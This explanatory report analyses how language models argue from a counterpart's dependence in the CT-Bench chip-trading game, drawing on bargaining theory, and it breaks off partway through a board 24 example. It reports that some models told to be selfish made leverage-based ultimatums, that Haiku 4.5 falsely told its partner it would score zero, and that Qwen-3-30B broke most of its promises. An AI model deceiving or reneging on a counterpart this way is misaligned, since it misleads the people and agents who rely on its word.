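# Power exploitation in bargaining: how language models argue from a counterpart's dependence

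## What power exploitation is, and the game in which it was measured

Power exploitation is a bargaining tactic in which one party asks for better terms by arguing that the other depends on it more, or that its own cooperation is worth more. Landlords use it when they remind tenants how few flats are on the market. Language models also use it when they negotiate with each other. CT-Bench is a two-player game in which models trade coloured chips to reach a goal. On board 53, one copy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, opened talks with a second copy by offering 0 points and asking for 20, "because you need my reds and I don't need anything from you". The second copy admitted that it needed the help and objected to the amount, but eventually agreed to give 18 points and receive none.

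In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) mainly study whether binding agreements help selfish agents cooperate. As a side investigation, they listed ten bargaining tactics and had GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, look for them in the negotiations. In one of these tactics, power exploitation, a player explicitly argues "that the other player depends more on them", or that its own cooperation is more valuable, "to justify a better deal". Their example comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on a board where one player could reach the goal alone and the other could not. Haiku told its counterpart "I don't need to trade with you at all" and saw no rational basis for a contract. It then added that it could help the other player across the red squares, but "only if the trade terms are highly favorable to me".

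The argument has to be explicit, so a player who demands 18 points without giving a reason is not exploiting power in this sense, however strong its position. It also has to support a demand, so a player who only mentions that its partner is two red chips short while they plan a joint route is not exploiting power either. The argument can rest on the other player's dependence or on a claim that the player's own contribution is worth more. A player can make the second claim even when each side needs the other. On some CT-Bench boards, for instance, both squares next to the goal have the same colour, and whoever holds chips of that colour could say that its help matters most. Despite the word "exploitation", the definition does not require the terms to be unfair or the claim to be false.

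### Outside options, dependence and surplus

We can define "depends more" with a few terms from bargaining theory, which Muthoo (2000) explains in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* using the sale of a house. Aruna would sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and they disagree only about the price.

A party's outside option is the best result it can get without the agreement. If nobody else wants the house, Aruna's outside option is to keep a house she values at £50,000, and Mohan's is to keep his money. The surplus is the total the parties get from an agreement minus the sum of their outside options; here it is £20,000. A party's gain is what it gets from the agreement minus its outside option. At a price of £60,000, Aruna and Mohan each gain £10,000.

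Dependence is how much a party loses if the other refuses to cooperate, given its outside option. At a price of £60,000, Aruna and Mohan would each lose £10,000 if the other walked away, so they depend on each other equally. Suppose another buyer then makes Aruna a firm offer of £59,000. She now loses only £1,000 if Mohan walks away, while he still loses £10,000 if she does. Mohan has become the more dependent party, although neither the house nor his wish for it has changed, and the surplus has shrunk to £11,000. If Aruna tells him that he should pay £66,000 because she has another buyer and he has no other house, she is exploiting power. Whether he has a good reason to pay more is a separate question, and bargaining theory supports her demand less than she might expect.

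Negotiation textbooks call the outside option a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". In *PieArena*, a test of language models on business-school negotiation exercises, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) write the value of a deal to party 1 as u₁ and the value of that party's BATNA as b₁. Party 1's gain is then u₁ − b₁, party 2's is u₂ − b₂, and a deal is worth signing for both sides only if both gains are positive. This report uses "surplus" for the sum of the two gains, (u₁ − b₁) + (u₂ − b₂). Zhu and colleagues call that sum the "total pie" and use "surplus" for a single party's gain.

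### Neighbouring tactics, threats and lies

Four other tactics on Wyse and colleagues' list are easy to confuse with power exploitation. An ultimatum presents an offer as final, or threatens to withdraw cooperation if the other side rejects it. A player can issue one without having an advantage or claiming anything about who depends on whom. An extreme opening demand is defined by its size. Llama Scout, a Meta model, opened one negotiation by asking for five blue chips and offering nothing, giving as its only reason that the contract would benefit itself. A dependence argument can also support a modest demand. In another sample message from the paper, a model offers 2 points and asks for 5, arguing that "I can reach my goal independently, but you need my help".

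An appeal to fairness can also argue from dependence, but the dependence is equal on both sides and so are the proposed terms. On a board where neither player could finish alone, GPT-4.1 wrote "Since we each need the other" and proposed that each give the other 10 points. Deadline pressure instead invokes a limit on time or turns to hurry the other side into accepting. The limit ends the talks for both players, even if one has more to lose.

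Real messages mix these tactics. The paper's example of an ultimatum comes from Alibaba's Qwen-3-235B, which wrote "I strictly benefit or I walk". The same message also made a claim about dependence, warning the other player that it would "likely fail without red chip support". In the paper's example of deadline pressure, Haiku 4.5 wrote under the words "My Final Offer" that "If you don't accept this, I proceed independently and you score 0 points." The quoted lines mention no turn limit, and they read as an ultimatum that rests on the other player's supposed dependence. A count of tactics will therefore be sensitive to how the classifier handles such overlaps.

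Some of these messages come close to threats. In the ordinary sense, a speaker who threatens harm says it will push the other side below its outside option, for example by damaging its property. A player who exploits power says at most that it will stay away, which leaves the other side with whatever it could have achieved alone. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) defines threats more broadly, as any message between bargaining models that amounts to "If you do not change, I will make your bargaining situation worse". A warning that the speaker will raise its own claim counts, but mentioning a fallback counts only if the speaker uses it as leverage to make the opponent change. By that rule, "pay me 20 points or I finish without you" is a threat, but "I can finish without you" is not. Many cases of power exploitation would count as threats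 under this definition.

Lying is a separate fault from power exploitation, because it depends on whether the claim is true. On board 53, GPT-4.1 argued from a dependence that was real, since the first copy could reach the goal without help and the second could not. Haiku also argued from dependence when it wrote "you score 0 points", but the claim was false because both players on that board had a route of their own.

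### The rules of CT-Bench

CT-Bench derives from Colored Trails, a game that Grosz, Kraus and colleagues introduced in 2004 in *The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making*. They used it to study how people and computer agents behave when some players lack chips that others hold, a relation they called "task dependence". *Colored Trails*, by Gal, Grosz and colleagues, describes a two-player version on a 4 by 4 board that already recorded what each side would score without a deal, which the paper calls the "no negotiation alternative".

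In Wyse and colleagues' game, P-Red and P-Blue both start in the top-left corner of a 4 by 4 board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. They move one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, and a player gives up one chip of the matching colour for each square it enters. The start and the goal are green, seven of the other squares are red, and seven are blue. Each player begins with 16 chips, two green and fourteen of its own colour.

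A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and a player who doesn't reach it scores zero. Each player tries to maximize its own score and earns nothing for beating the other. The shortest route takes six steps, so a player who can complete it with its own chips keeps ten and scores 70.

Whether a player can finish alone depends on where the colours lie. Wyse and colleagues generated all 3,432 possible layouts, sorted them by who could finish alone, and drew 80 boards for the experiments.

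| Board type | Who can finish alone | Boards |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Both players | 20 |
| Mutually dependent | Neither; each needs exactly two chips from the other | 20 |
| Asymmetric | P-Red only; P-Blue needs at least one chip from P-Red | 40 |

On an asymmetric board, P-Red is thus the independent player and P-Blue the dependent one. Suppose P-Red has a six-step route in its own colour, while P-Blue is one red chip short on its own six-step route. Without a deal, P-Red scores 70 and P-Blue scores zero. If P-Red supplies the chip for the missing step, it finishes with one chip fewer and scores 65, while P-Blue spends only five of its own chips and scores 75. The surplus is 70 points, but P-Red gives up 5 to create it, so a selfish P-Red has no reason to help unless P-Blue offers something in return.

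Players can settle this through trade during the game. In the simpler version, they swap chips directly. In the second version, which produced the paper's main results, a player promises to pay for a certain number of its partner's future steps, but nothing forces it to keep the promise. Contracts add enforcement. Before anyone moves, the two players have up to 8 turns of free conversation to agree on a contract, and a separate model, Qwen-3-235B, acts as judge. For the points contract and the tile contract, the judge turns the agreed terms into a structured record that both players must accept.

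In a points contract, each player promises the other between 0 and 20 points, which the program transfers at the end of the game if the promising player has reached the goal. The contract on board 53 was of this kind. It gave P-Red a stake in P-Blue's success but did not oblige P-Red to hand over a chip, so any help had to come through the ordinary trading that followed.

Wyse and colleagues capped transfers at 20 points so that no final score could fall below zero. The cap also limits how harsh a deal can be. In the worked case, the most lopsided contract allowed has P-Blue transfer 20 points and P-Red none. P-Red would finish with 85 points, a gain of 15, and P-Blue with 55, a gain of 55, so the dependent player would still get most of the surplus. P-Red's gain shrinks by 5 points for each further chip that P-Blue needs, and at four chips the maximum transfer only just offsets P-Red's loss.

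A tile contract lists the squares that each player will pay for on the other's behalf. When a player steps onto a listed square, the other player automatically gives it the required chip, or immediately scores zero if it has run out of that colour. Under this contract, the dependent player can offer only to cover blue squares in return, which helps P-Red only if its route crosses them. The paper also tests a looser variant in which the conversation serves as the contract and the judge decides at each move whether the agreement covers it.

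If 8 turns pass without agreement, the game continues without a contract and the players may still trade. This makes the dependent player's outside option harder to determine than it appears from the rules. The paper's baseline of zero for P-Blue assumes no dealings of any kind, but P-Blue might still get its chip through an ordinary trade a few moves after rejecting a bad contract.

### What the models were told, and whom they faced

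The instructions are directly relevant to how often a model would argue from dependence. Every prompt began by telling the model, "You are a selfish agent who only cares about your own score." It told the model to cooperate only if it would strictly benefit, and otherwise to ignore the other player. Wyse and colleagues chose this wording to discourage overly pro-social behaviour. The prompts they print do not tell the model to use leverage or suggest any bargaining tactic, so the models chose to argue from dependence themselves, although they were given the selfish aim. The results are therefore evidence about models told to be selfish, and an assistant with less selfish instructions might argue quite differently.

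Each prompt gave the player a best route to its goal and the chips that route required, along with the same information about its opponent. This made sense for the researchers' aim of testing strategy rather than path-finding, but it meant that a model could see its counterpart's weakness without having to discover it. Negotiators outside the laboratory seldom have such information, and in PieArena, Zhu and colleagues keep each side's outside option private. Wyse and colleagues did hide each player's position from the other in one additional experiment, but only with GPT-4.1.

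The researchers tested six models, all from 2025: GPT-4.1, Haiku 4.5, Llama Maverick, Llama Scout, Qwen-3-235B and the smaller Qwen-3-30B. In the main experiments, each model played against an identical copy of itself, so one that pressed its advantage hard always met a counterpart with the same skill and the same readiness to give in. The results therefore cannot show how it would fare against a tougher or more pliable opponent. In a smaller test, the researchers paired GPT-4.1 with Haiku 4.5 and with Qwen-3-30B, but only on mutually dependent boards, where neither side starts with an advantage.

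P-Red opens every contract negotiation and is always the independent player on asymmetric boards, which complicates any comparison between the two players. If P-Red gets good terms on those boards, the reason may be partly its independence and partly that it made the first offer. The paper reports signs of a first-mover advantage in points contracts on boards where the two players are otherwise evenly placed.

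## How much dependence should change the terms, according to bargaining theory

The two copies of GPT-4.1 on board 53 were equally skilled, so P-Red's stronger position came from the layout of the squares. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on this kind of observation. He objected to calling a person or group "powerful" without saying over whom, because the same person may dominate one partner and defer to another. In his theory, power belongs to the relation between two parties, and A's power over B equals B's dependence on A.

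B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants the things A controls, and falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere, counting what B would have to give up to do so. A home builder depends heavily on a lender if he is set on building and no one else will lend to him. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. A can have this power without using it, and it becomes visible only when A demands something B would rather not give. A's power advantage is A's power over B minus B's power over A. Two parties who depend on each other heavily and equally therefore have a great deal of power over each other, but neither has an advantage.

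Emerson gave the example of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns deciding what to play. A third child then moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. A now depends less on B, who still has no other playmate. Emerson expected A to slowly start dominating B, even if none of the children understood why. Dependence can therefore change the terms of a relationship without anyone using it as an argument.

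He thought such relations were unstable and listed four ways in which they move back towards balance:

- B loses interest in what A offers.
- B finds another source, such as a new playmate.
- B gives A more reason to value the relation, for instance through status or money.
- B joins forces with A's other partners, so that A can no longer play them off against each other. Emerson's example is organised labour.

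He distinguished these from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. That makes the current demand easier to bear but leaves the party just as dependent when the next one comes.

The dependent player in CT-Bench, P-Blue, cannot use most of these remedies. The prompt fixes what it wants, the board fixes its routes, and there is no third player to turn to. P-Blue can still use a points contract to give P-Red a stake in its success. If P-Blue promises to give P-Red 18 points on reaching the goal, P-Red loses those points when P-Blue gets stuck.

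Emerson's theory explains why P-Red can expect better terms, but not how much better. He left it to empirical research to determine how wants and alternatives combine. In the two experiments he reported, group members conformed more if they had invested more in the group and less if other groups accepted them. Those results support the direction of his claims, but we need bargaining theory to work out the price of a red chip.

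### Equal gains: the Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to the bargaining problem in 1950. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains that economists before him tended to attribute the outcome to a vague "bargaining ability". Nash instead assumed that both parties are fully rational and equally skilled. The outcome then depends on their preferences, including their attitudes to risk, and on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree.

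Write u₁ and u₂ for what the parties get from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ for what they get without one. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximizes the product

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

If the parties can transfer money or points one for one, and each cares only about the amount it ends up with, then an agreement divides a fixed total V. The product is largest when the two gains are equal, which gives

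u₁ = V/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Each extra pound that a party could get without the agreement thus gets it half a pound more in the agreement. Because both parties gain equally from the agreement, they would also lose the same amount if the talks failed. If we measure dependence by that loss, the parties are equally dependent at the Nash solution, so neither has a power advantage in Emerson's sense.

The calculations below are this report's own unless credited to a source. In the house sale between Aruna and Mohan, the Nash price is £60,000 if there is no other buyer. If we count the rival's firm offer of £59,000 as Aruna's disagreement payoff, she and Mohan split the remaining £11,000 equally, and the price rises to £64,500. Her argument that Mohan needs her more than she needs him therefore justifies an increase of £4,500, but not the £66,000 price she asked for, which would require a rival offer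 of £62,000.

### When an alternative is too weak to matter

Several economists have argued that even £4,500 is too much. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) wrote that economists had often "naively" used outside options as the disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. Their analysis starts from what each party would actually do at each stage of the talks. It leads to the outside option principle, under which an outside option affects the deal only if the party would do better by taking it.

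This is because Mohan should believe Aruna's threat to sell to the other buyer only if she would do better by carrying it out. Without that buyer, Mohan and Aruna would settle on £60,000. The rival offer is £59,000, so Aruna would rather keep bargaining with Mohan than accept it. Mohan knows this and can ignore the threat, and the price stays at £60,000. If the rival offered £63,000, Aruna would leave unless Mohan matched it, but he would not have to pay more than that because she has no better alternative. When neither party loses much by waiting, the party with the better alternative gets half the total or its outside option, whichever is larger.

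In the formal model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. Each round of delay multiplies the pie's value by δ, a number slightly below 1. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that the party who makes the first offer gets 1/(1+δ) and the other gets δ/(1+δ). With δ at 0.9, the shares are about 53% and 47%, and they approach equality as δ approaches 1. A party may also refuse an offer and leave for an outside option. An outside option changes these shares only if it is worth more than δ/(1+δ), or roughly half the pie. If the second party has such an option, worth e₂, the first party gets 1 − e₂.

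The same reasoning applies to wages. In the example that opens Muthoo's *Outside Options* (2009), an academic economist negotiates with one university while holding a fixed offer from another. The rival offer sets a minimum for her wage, but it makes no difference if she would have been paid more anyway.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton also ran an experiment, in which this prediction performed well against the conventional use of Nash's formula. The theoretical result, however, depends on the assumption that a party who wants to leave must first hear and refuse an offer from the other side, which gives the other side a last chance to persuade that party to stay. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein compare this with quick deals over the telephone, where a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer. In that case, the listener believes a threat that the offer is final in some equilibria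 but not in others.

More outcomes are possible if the rival also bargains, rather than making one fixed offer. Abreu and Manea's *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* studies a seller who faces two buyers, one of whom values the good at h and the other at a lower amount l. The principle predicts a price close to h/2 or l, whichever is higher. But when the parties are very patient, the seller can obtain any price between h/2 and h in some equilibrium. In Aruna's case, measuring from her own valuation of £50,000, this means any price from £60,000 to £70,000. Her demand for £66,000 is therefore consistent with the theory, but the theory gives Mohan no particular reason to accept it over £61,000.

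Desperation can also weaken a party by making it harder to wait. In the alternating-offers model, the party that delay hurts more gets a smaller share. Muthoo's example is someone long out of work who will accept almost any wage. If Mohan urgently needs a house while Aruna can wait, he may end up paying close to £69,000, even though she has no other buyer. How much waiting hurts him is different from how much he would lose if the deal never happened, but the claim that "you need this more than I do" often conflates the two. In CT-Bench, a player loses no points by prolonging the talks, so patience gives neither side an obvious advantage.

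### Which fallback belongs in the formula

Nash's formula and the outside option principle can be reconciled. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) analysed two versions of the alternating-offers model. The parties want to settle because they value time in the first version, and because the talks might break down in the second. Both versions lead to Nash's solution as these pressures become very small, provided one chooses the right disagreement point for each.

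In Muthoo's version of the house sale, talks might break down for reasons outside the parties' control. Every day there is a small chance that the housing market will pick up, which would end the scope for a deal between Aruna and Mohan. Aruna would then sell to someone else at a profit of £3,000, and Mohan would buy another house and come out £7,000 ahead. Subtracting these fallback profits from the £20,000 surplus leaves £10,000 to bargain over, and splitting that equally gives a price of £58,000. Both fallbacks are worth less than the £10,000 each party would get from an even split of the full surplus, so under the outside option principle they would not affect the price. They matter here because the market could force them on both parties, even though neither would choose them.

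Muthoo also distinguishes an outside option from an inside option, which is what a party gets while the disagreement lasts. Aruna, for example, can keep living in her house while she haggles with Mohan. For a married couple, the outside options are what each would get from a divorce, and the inside options are what each gets from staying married without much cooperation. A spouse who would never leave may still have a strong bargaining position if life during the disagreement is comfortable.

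A negotiator who says "I have an alternative" has not given enough information to set the terms. The other side also needs to know whether the speaker would choose that alternative over the deal on offer, and whether it might be forced on both of them. The answers make a large difference on board 53.

### The benchmarks on board 53

P-Blue said it needed only one red chip. Suppose this was correct, both players can take six-step routes, and they make no other trade. The scores are then the same as in the earlier one-chip example: P-Red gets 70 and P-Blue gets 0 without help, and they get 65 and 75 with it. If P-Blue transfers t points to P-Red in return, P-Red ends with 65 + t and P-Blue with 75 − t. The total is 140 for any t, so the transfer only changes how the points are divided.

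P-Red needs at least 5 points to cover the cost of the chip. At t = 5, both players finish with 70. For equal gains, t − 5 must equal 75 − t, so t = 40 and each player gains 35, but the contract allows at most 20.

| Outcome | Transfer t | P-Red's score (gain) | P-Blue's score (gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal final scores | 5 | 70 (0) | 70 (70) |
| Contract the players agreed | 18 | 83 (13) | 57 (57) |
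| Largest transfer allowed | 20 | 85 (15) | 55 (55) |
| Equal gains | 40 | 105 (35) | 35 (35) |

With the no-help scores as the disagreement point, Nash's formula gives a transfer of 40, which exceeds the cap. Among the allowed contracts, the product of the gains, (t − 5)(75 − t), is largest at t = 20, which was P-Red's opening demand. The dependent player did slightly better than this benchmark, and the independent player settled for 19% of the surplus.

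The outside option principle gives a very different result if we apply it to the whole 140 points. Half of that is 70, which is what P-Red can score alone. Its alternative is therefore no better than an even split, so the transfer should be 5, which would compensate P-Red for its chip and add nothing for its independence. By this benchmark, the agreed 18 points are 13 more than dependence justifies.

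The gap comes from which points the players are assumed to be dividing. Applying the principle to all 140 points treats P-Red's 70 as something it forgoes while the players argue, like a job offer it can take only by leaving. In CT-Bench, however, the talks end after at most 8 turns, and P-Red then walks to the goal and collects its points. The 70 is what it gets if talks fail, which is closer to Muthoo's case of breakdown than to a rival offer it must choose to accept. If so, the players are bargaining only over the 70 points that the help creates, and splitting those evenly again gives a transfer of 40. Nash's benchmark fits this game better, though it was designed for bargaining without a fixed last turn.

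The fixed turn limit may give P-Red a further advantage. P-Red opens the talks, so if the players alternate for 8 turns, it makes the last offer that P-Blue can accept, on turn 7. At that point, a selfish P-Blue that expects to score zero otherwise should accept any transfer below 75, so only the cap would limit P-Red to 20.

The result also holds when P-Blue needs more chips. If P-Blue is k red chips short, P-Red needs 5k points to break even, and equal gains require a transfer of 35 + 5k points. Under these assumptions, the cap is too low for equal gains on any asymmetric board, so no points contract can give the independent player as much as Nash's formula would. Whether that player ought to get that much is a moral question, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein say their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what makes an agreement just.

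### What the dependent player could get without a contract

All these calculations set P-Blue's outside option at zero, which is probably too low because the players can still trade after the talks fail. In the version of the game with direct swaps, P-Blue could offer two blue chips for one red chip. Leftover chips are worth 5 points whatever their colour, so P-Red would finish with 75 points and P-Blue with 65, both more than they could score alone.

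Wyse and colleagues found that without contracts, both players sometimes beat their solo scores on asymmetric boards, but not often. With direct swaps, this happened on 20% of those boards on average, with Llama Maverick at 42% and GPT-4.1 at 7%. When players could only promise to pay for each other's steps, it never happened with any model. P-Blue could still reach the goal in that version if P-Red helped at a loss. Llama Maverick got both players to the goal in 95% of its games across all board types, so its P-Blue must have received help on most asymmetric boards. The figure for GPT-4.1 was 43%, and neither player needed help on a quarter of all boards.

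A P-Blue that expects to score b points without a contract should therefore transfer fewer points. If P-Red's outside option stays at 70, equal gains require a transfer of 40 − b/2. The agreed 18 points would give equal gains if P-Blue could expect 44 points from trading later. A copy of Llama Maverick might reasonably expect that much, but a copy of GPT-4.1 would have weaker grounds for doing so. The dependent player's bargaining position depends partly on how generous it expects its counterpart to be if the talks fail, which the board and chip counts don't show.

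### Whose cooperation is worth more

Wyse and colleagues' definition of power exploitation also covers the claim that one's own cooperation is more valuable. It is unclear what this could mean between two parties. On board 53, cooperation creates a surplus of 70 points, which is lost if either P-Red or P-Blue withdraws. Each player's participation is therefore worth the same to the agreement, even though only one of them supplies a chip.

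P-Red could mean that its chip is worth far more to P-Blue than P-Red loses by giving it up. That is true, since a chip worth 5 points lets P-Blue score 75, but it describes the size of the surplus and doesn't settle who should get it. P-Red could also mean that it would do better than P-Blue if the talks failed. The benchmarks above already account for these outside options, so counting them again as a greater "contribution" would penalize P-Blue twice for the same weakness.

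The Shapley value is a precise measure of each party's contribution to an agreement. If the parties join one at a time, a party's Shapley value is the amount by which its arrival raises what the group can achieve, averaged over all possible orders. On board 53, P-Red can achieve 70 alone, P-Blue 0, and the two together 140. P-Red adds 70 if it comes first and 140 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 105. P-Blue adds 0 or 70, so its value is 35. The Nash solution gives the same scores, since it also gives P-Red the 70 it could have scored alone and divides the remaining 70 equally.

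With three parties, one person's cooperation can be worth more than the others'. Suppose one person has a right glove and two others each have a left glove. A matching pair is worth £1, and a single glove nothing. The three could arrive in six orders. The owner of the right glove completes a pair in the four orders where at least one left glove is already there, so the Shapley value of the right glove is 4/6, or 2/3. The owner of a given left glove completes a pair only by arriving second, just after the owner of the right glove. This happens in one order out of six, so each left glove has a value of 1/6.

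The owners' values differ because only the owner of the right glove is irreplaceable. The other two people can still make a pair if an owner of a left glove leaves, but not if the owner of the right glove does. With only one left glove in the game, each owner's value would be 1/2, although the right glove would be just as necessary as before. The outside option principle can give an irreplaceable party even more than the Shapley value does. If two buyers value a good equally, l equals h in Abreu and Manea's setting, and the predicted price gives the seller the entire surplus.

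The example also shows why Emerson counted joining forces as a way of restoring balance. If the two owners of left gloves agree to bargain as one, the game has two parties again, and the owners get 1/2 between them, or 1/4 each instead of 1/6. In a CT-Bench game, neither P-Red nor P-Blue has competing partners to choose from. A player who says its cooperation is worth more is usually restating that it can manage alone, or borrowing an argument from markets where the other side is easy to replace.

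### Dependence that shifts after the deal

The benchmarks use each party's dependence at the time of signing. In many agreements, one side must pay or do its part first, which weakens its position. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Wyse and colleagues give the example of someone who pays a contractor to build a house that won't be ready for more than a year. The customer can choose among contractors before paying, but then depends on the one they chose, who may do less than promised or ask for more money.

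The same thing can happen on CT-Bench boards where neither player can finish alone. When both squares next to the goal have the same colour, the player who holds chips of that colour has what Wyse and colleagues call "bottleneck control". Suppose both squares are red, each player has promised to spend chips on two of the other's steps, and P-Blue's last missing step is one of those red squares. If both keep their promises on six-step routes, each scores 70, so at the start each would lose 70 points if the other refused to cooperate.

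Now suppose P-Blue has already used its chips to cover both of P-Red's blue steps and reaches the red square. P-Red can finish with its own chips. Keeping its promise would use one more chip, so P-Red scores 70 if it keeps the promise and 75 if it refuses. P-Blue scores zero if P-Red refuses. The players began as equals, but now only P-Blue depends on the other. P-Red could use this position to demand better terms, or it could keep the chip.

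A points contract changes this calculation. If P-Blue has promised P-Red 10 points on reaching the goal, P-Red saves 5 points by refusing but forfeits 10. Any promise above 5 should be enough to make a selfish player pay. Wyse and colleagues found that the controlling player failed to pay for a promised step at the bottleneck at a rate of 0.30 without a contract and 0.21 with one. They call the drop modest, and it is smaller than the arithmetic implies. Some contracts may have promised too little, and some players may have misjudged their own interest. Because the rates measure broken promises, they show how risky a bottleneck is for the player who needs help, but not how often the other player uses it to argue for better terms.

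A player that pays first can lose heavily. On mutually dependent boards without contracts, Qwen-3-30B played P-Red against GPT-4.1. It let GPT-4.1 pay for its steps, reached the goal and then stopped cooperating. Qwen kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 only 3.2. Qwen probably wasn't exploiting its position deliberately, because it also broke 94% of its promises in games against a copy of itself, and on these boards those games left each player with an average of 5.8 points.

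With a points contract, GPT-4.1 did little better in the same pairing, averaging 3.9 points. With a tile contract, it averaged 48.5 points and Qwen averaged 65.2. Because the game enforces tile contracts automatically, GPT-4.1 no longer had to rely on Qwen to pay after GPT-4.1 had done its own part. A player that expects to become dependent halfway through therefore has reason to ask for an enforceable promise before it pays for anything, while the other side still needs its help.

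## The steps of a dependence argument, and the replies to it

P-Red opened the talks on board 53 by demanding 20 points, and gave one sentence of justification: P-Blue needed its red chips, and it needed nothing from P-Blue. With the unstated parts filled in, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. You cannot reach your goal without me.
2. I can reach my goal without you.
3. Whoever needs the deal less should get more of it.
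4. Therefore, you should accept these terms.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual. Anyone can check them on a CT-Bench board by comparing the squares with the chips, and the prompt gave both players the information to do so. Premise 3, which P-Red left unstated, is a claim about rationality or fairness. It could mean that a party with a lot to lose would be wise to settle for less, or that a party with little to lose deserves more. Nash's solution partly supports the claim about rationality, since a better fallback raises a party's payoff, but under the outside option principle a weak fallback does not affect the payoff. The claim about fairness needs a moral argument, which neither theory provides. P-Blue could therefore think it prudent to give up 18 points and still consider the deal unfair.

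Even if P-Blue accepts all three premises, it has no particular reason to transfer 20 points rather than 10. Suppose again that P-Blue needs one red chip and both players take six-step routes. If "more of it" means a higher final score, a transfer of 6 points is enough, because P-Red then finishes with 71 and P-Blue with 69. If it means a larger gain from the agreement, P-Red would need more than 40 points, and the contract allows only 20. So either every transfer from 6 to 20 points satisfies premise 3, or no transfer the rules permit does.

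Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney, in *Bargaining and Argument-based Negotiation*, define a contract as acceptable to an agent if it leaves the agent at least as well off as its best plan for acting alone. A possible deal is a contract acceptable to both agents. On board 53, if P-Blue can expect nothing without a contract and P-Red promises nothing in return, every whole-number transfer from 5 to 20 points is a possible deal. Premises 1 and 2 help establish this range of 16 deals but don't select one.

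To justify a particular figure, P-Red would also have to claim that it will refuse anything less. P-Blue cannot check that claim against the board, because it concerns P-Red's own intentions. P-Red's conduct soon showed that it would accept less than 20.

### Variants of the argument

Speakers often use only part of the argument. Haiku 4.5 relied on premise 2 when it wrote that it didn't need to trade at all. It then said it would help on highly favourable terms, which turned its independence into an argument for a better deal. The same premise can also lead to no deal. On a board where both players could finish alone, Qwen-3-30B wrote "I can get 70 points on my own" and decided not to propose a contract. Wyse and colleagues use this message as their example of refusing to negotiate.

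Another variant relies on the other party's need. After P-Blue offered 5 points on board 53, P-Red called this too low "considering you cannot reach your goal without me". Premise 1 alone gives neither side an advantage, because on a mutually dependent board each player could truthfully write the same sentence to the other. P-Red's reply had force only because its opening message had established that it could reach its own goal without P-Blue.

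A speaker can also appeal to how much its help is worth. Haiku's message did this to some extent by mentioning that it could help its counterpart cross the red squares efficiently. On board 53, P-Blue made the point instead, telling P-Red that it understood "the value of your assistance is high here". The value of the help indicates how large the surplus is, but not how to divide it.

The last variant appeals to what the helper loses or risks by helping. In the sample message from Wyse and colleagues that offers 2 points and asks for 5, the player adds that "I'm taking on more risk by helping you". A points contract carries such a risk, because the helper may spend a chip and receive nothing if its partner fails to reach the goal. The player can also give a figure in this variant, because the helper loses 5 points for every chip it gives up. The claim would be just as valid if the helper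 were the more dependent player.

The proposed terms, however, don't make up for that loss. If both players reach the goal, the helper receives 5 points and gives up 2, for a net 3 points. If it gives its partner even one chip without getting one back, it finishes 2 points below what it could have scored alone. On board 53, a player in the same position asked for 20 points and offered none. The two players argued from much the same facts about dependence, but one made a demand that would have left it worse off, while the other demanded the most that the rules allowed.

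### Board 53: true premises and a quick concession

Both factual premises were true on board 53, and P-Blue accepted them. It objected that 20 points was "quite steep" for a single red chip, given that P-Red needed nothing from P-Blue. Taken literally, this reasoning is backwards, because a player that needs nothing can refuse more easily. P-Blue probably meant that P-Red could spare the chip, since it then offered 5 points as a reward for helping "at minimal cost to yourself". But 5 points only made up for the loss of the chip, so P-Red would have gained nothing. It had good reason to refuse, because its instructions were to cooperate only if it would strictly benefit.

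P-Red refused, repeating that P-Blue could not finish without it rather than pointing out that 5 points would leave it no better off. It then lowered its demand to 18 points.

P-Blue then stopped questioning whether its need justified a high price. It acknowledged the value of the help and asked whether P-Red would settle for 15 points, but said in the same message that it would accept 18 if not. P-Red therefore had nothing to gain by agreeing to 15. It thanked P-Blue for its flexibility and kept its demand at 18, which P-Blue accepted in the sixth of eight available turns.

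The figures were 20, 5, 18, 15 and 18. P-Red came down by 2 points, while P-Blue went up by 13 from its first offer. Neither player gave a reason why 18 was better than 15. P-Blue had in effect conceded that its greater need entitled P-Red to more, and was arguing only about the amount.

Wyse and colleagues say the negotiation highlights the success of an aggressive approach. P-Red got most of what it asked for, but the transcript doesn't show how much the argument contributed. P-Red also opened with the highest demand allowed, which may have made 18 look like a concession. P-Blue then revealed what it was willing to pay, and this alone could account for the last 3 points. Separating these effects would require comparing games in which P-Red made the same demand with and without the argument.

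Both players also described the payment as conditional on P-Red's "assistance", although the structured record of a points contract cannot include that condition. The contract did not mention the chip whose price P-Blue was negotiating.

### Board 24: a false premise that the other side accepted

Two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiated a tile contract on board 24, where neither could finish alone. They named the squares by row and column, from (0,0) at the start to (3,3) at the goal. P-Red began by saying, correctly, that it needed blue chips and P-Blue needed red ones. It offered to cover two squares for P-Blue if P-Blue covered two for it.

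The offer contained two mistakes. It had P-Red supplying a red chip to P-Blue for (1,0) and P-Blue supplying a blue chip to P-Red for the same square, although a square has only one colour. P-Red also wanted blue chips for both (0,1) and (1,0), but these squares were both next to the start, so a six-step route could use only one of them. P-Blue noticed that (1,0) was blue and that a red chip would be useless there.

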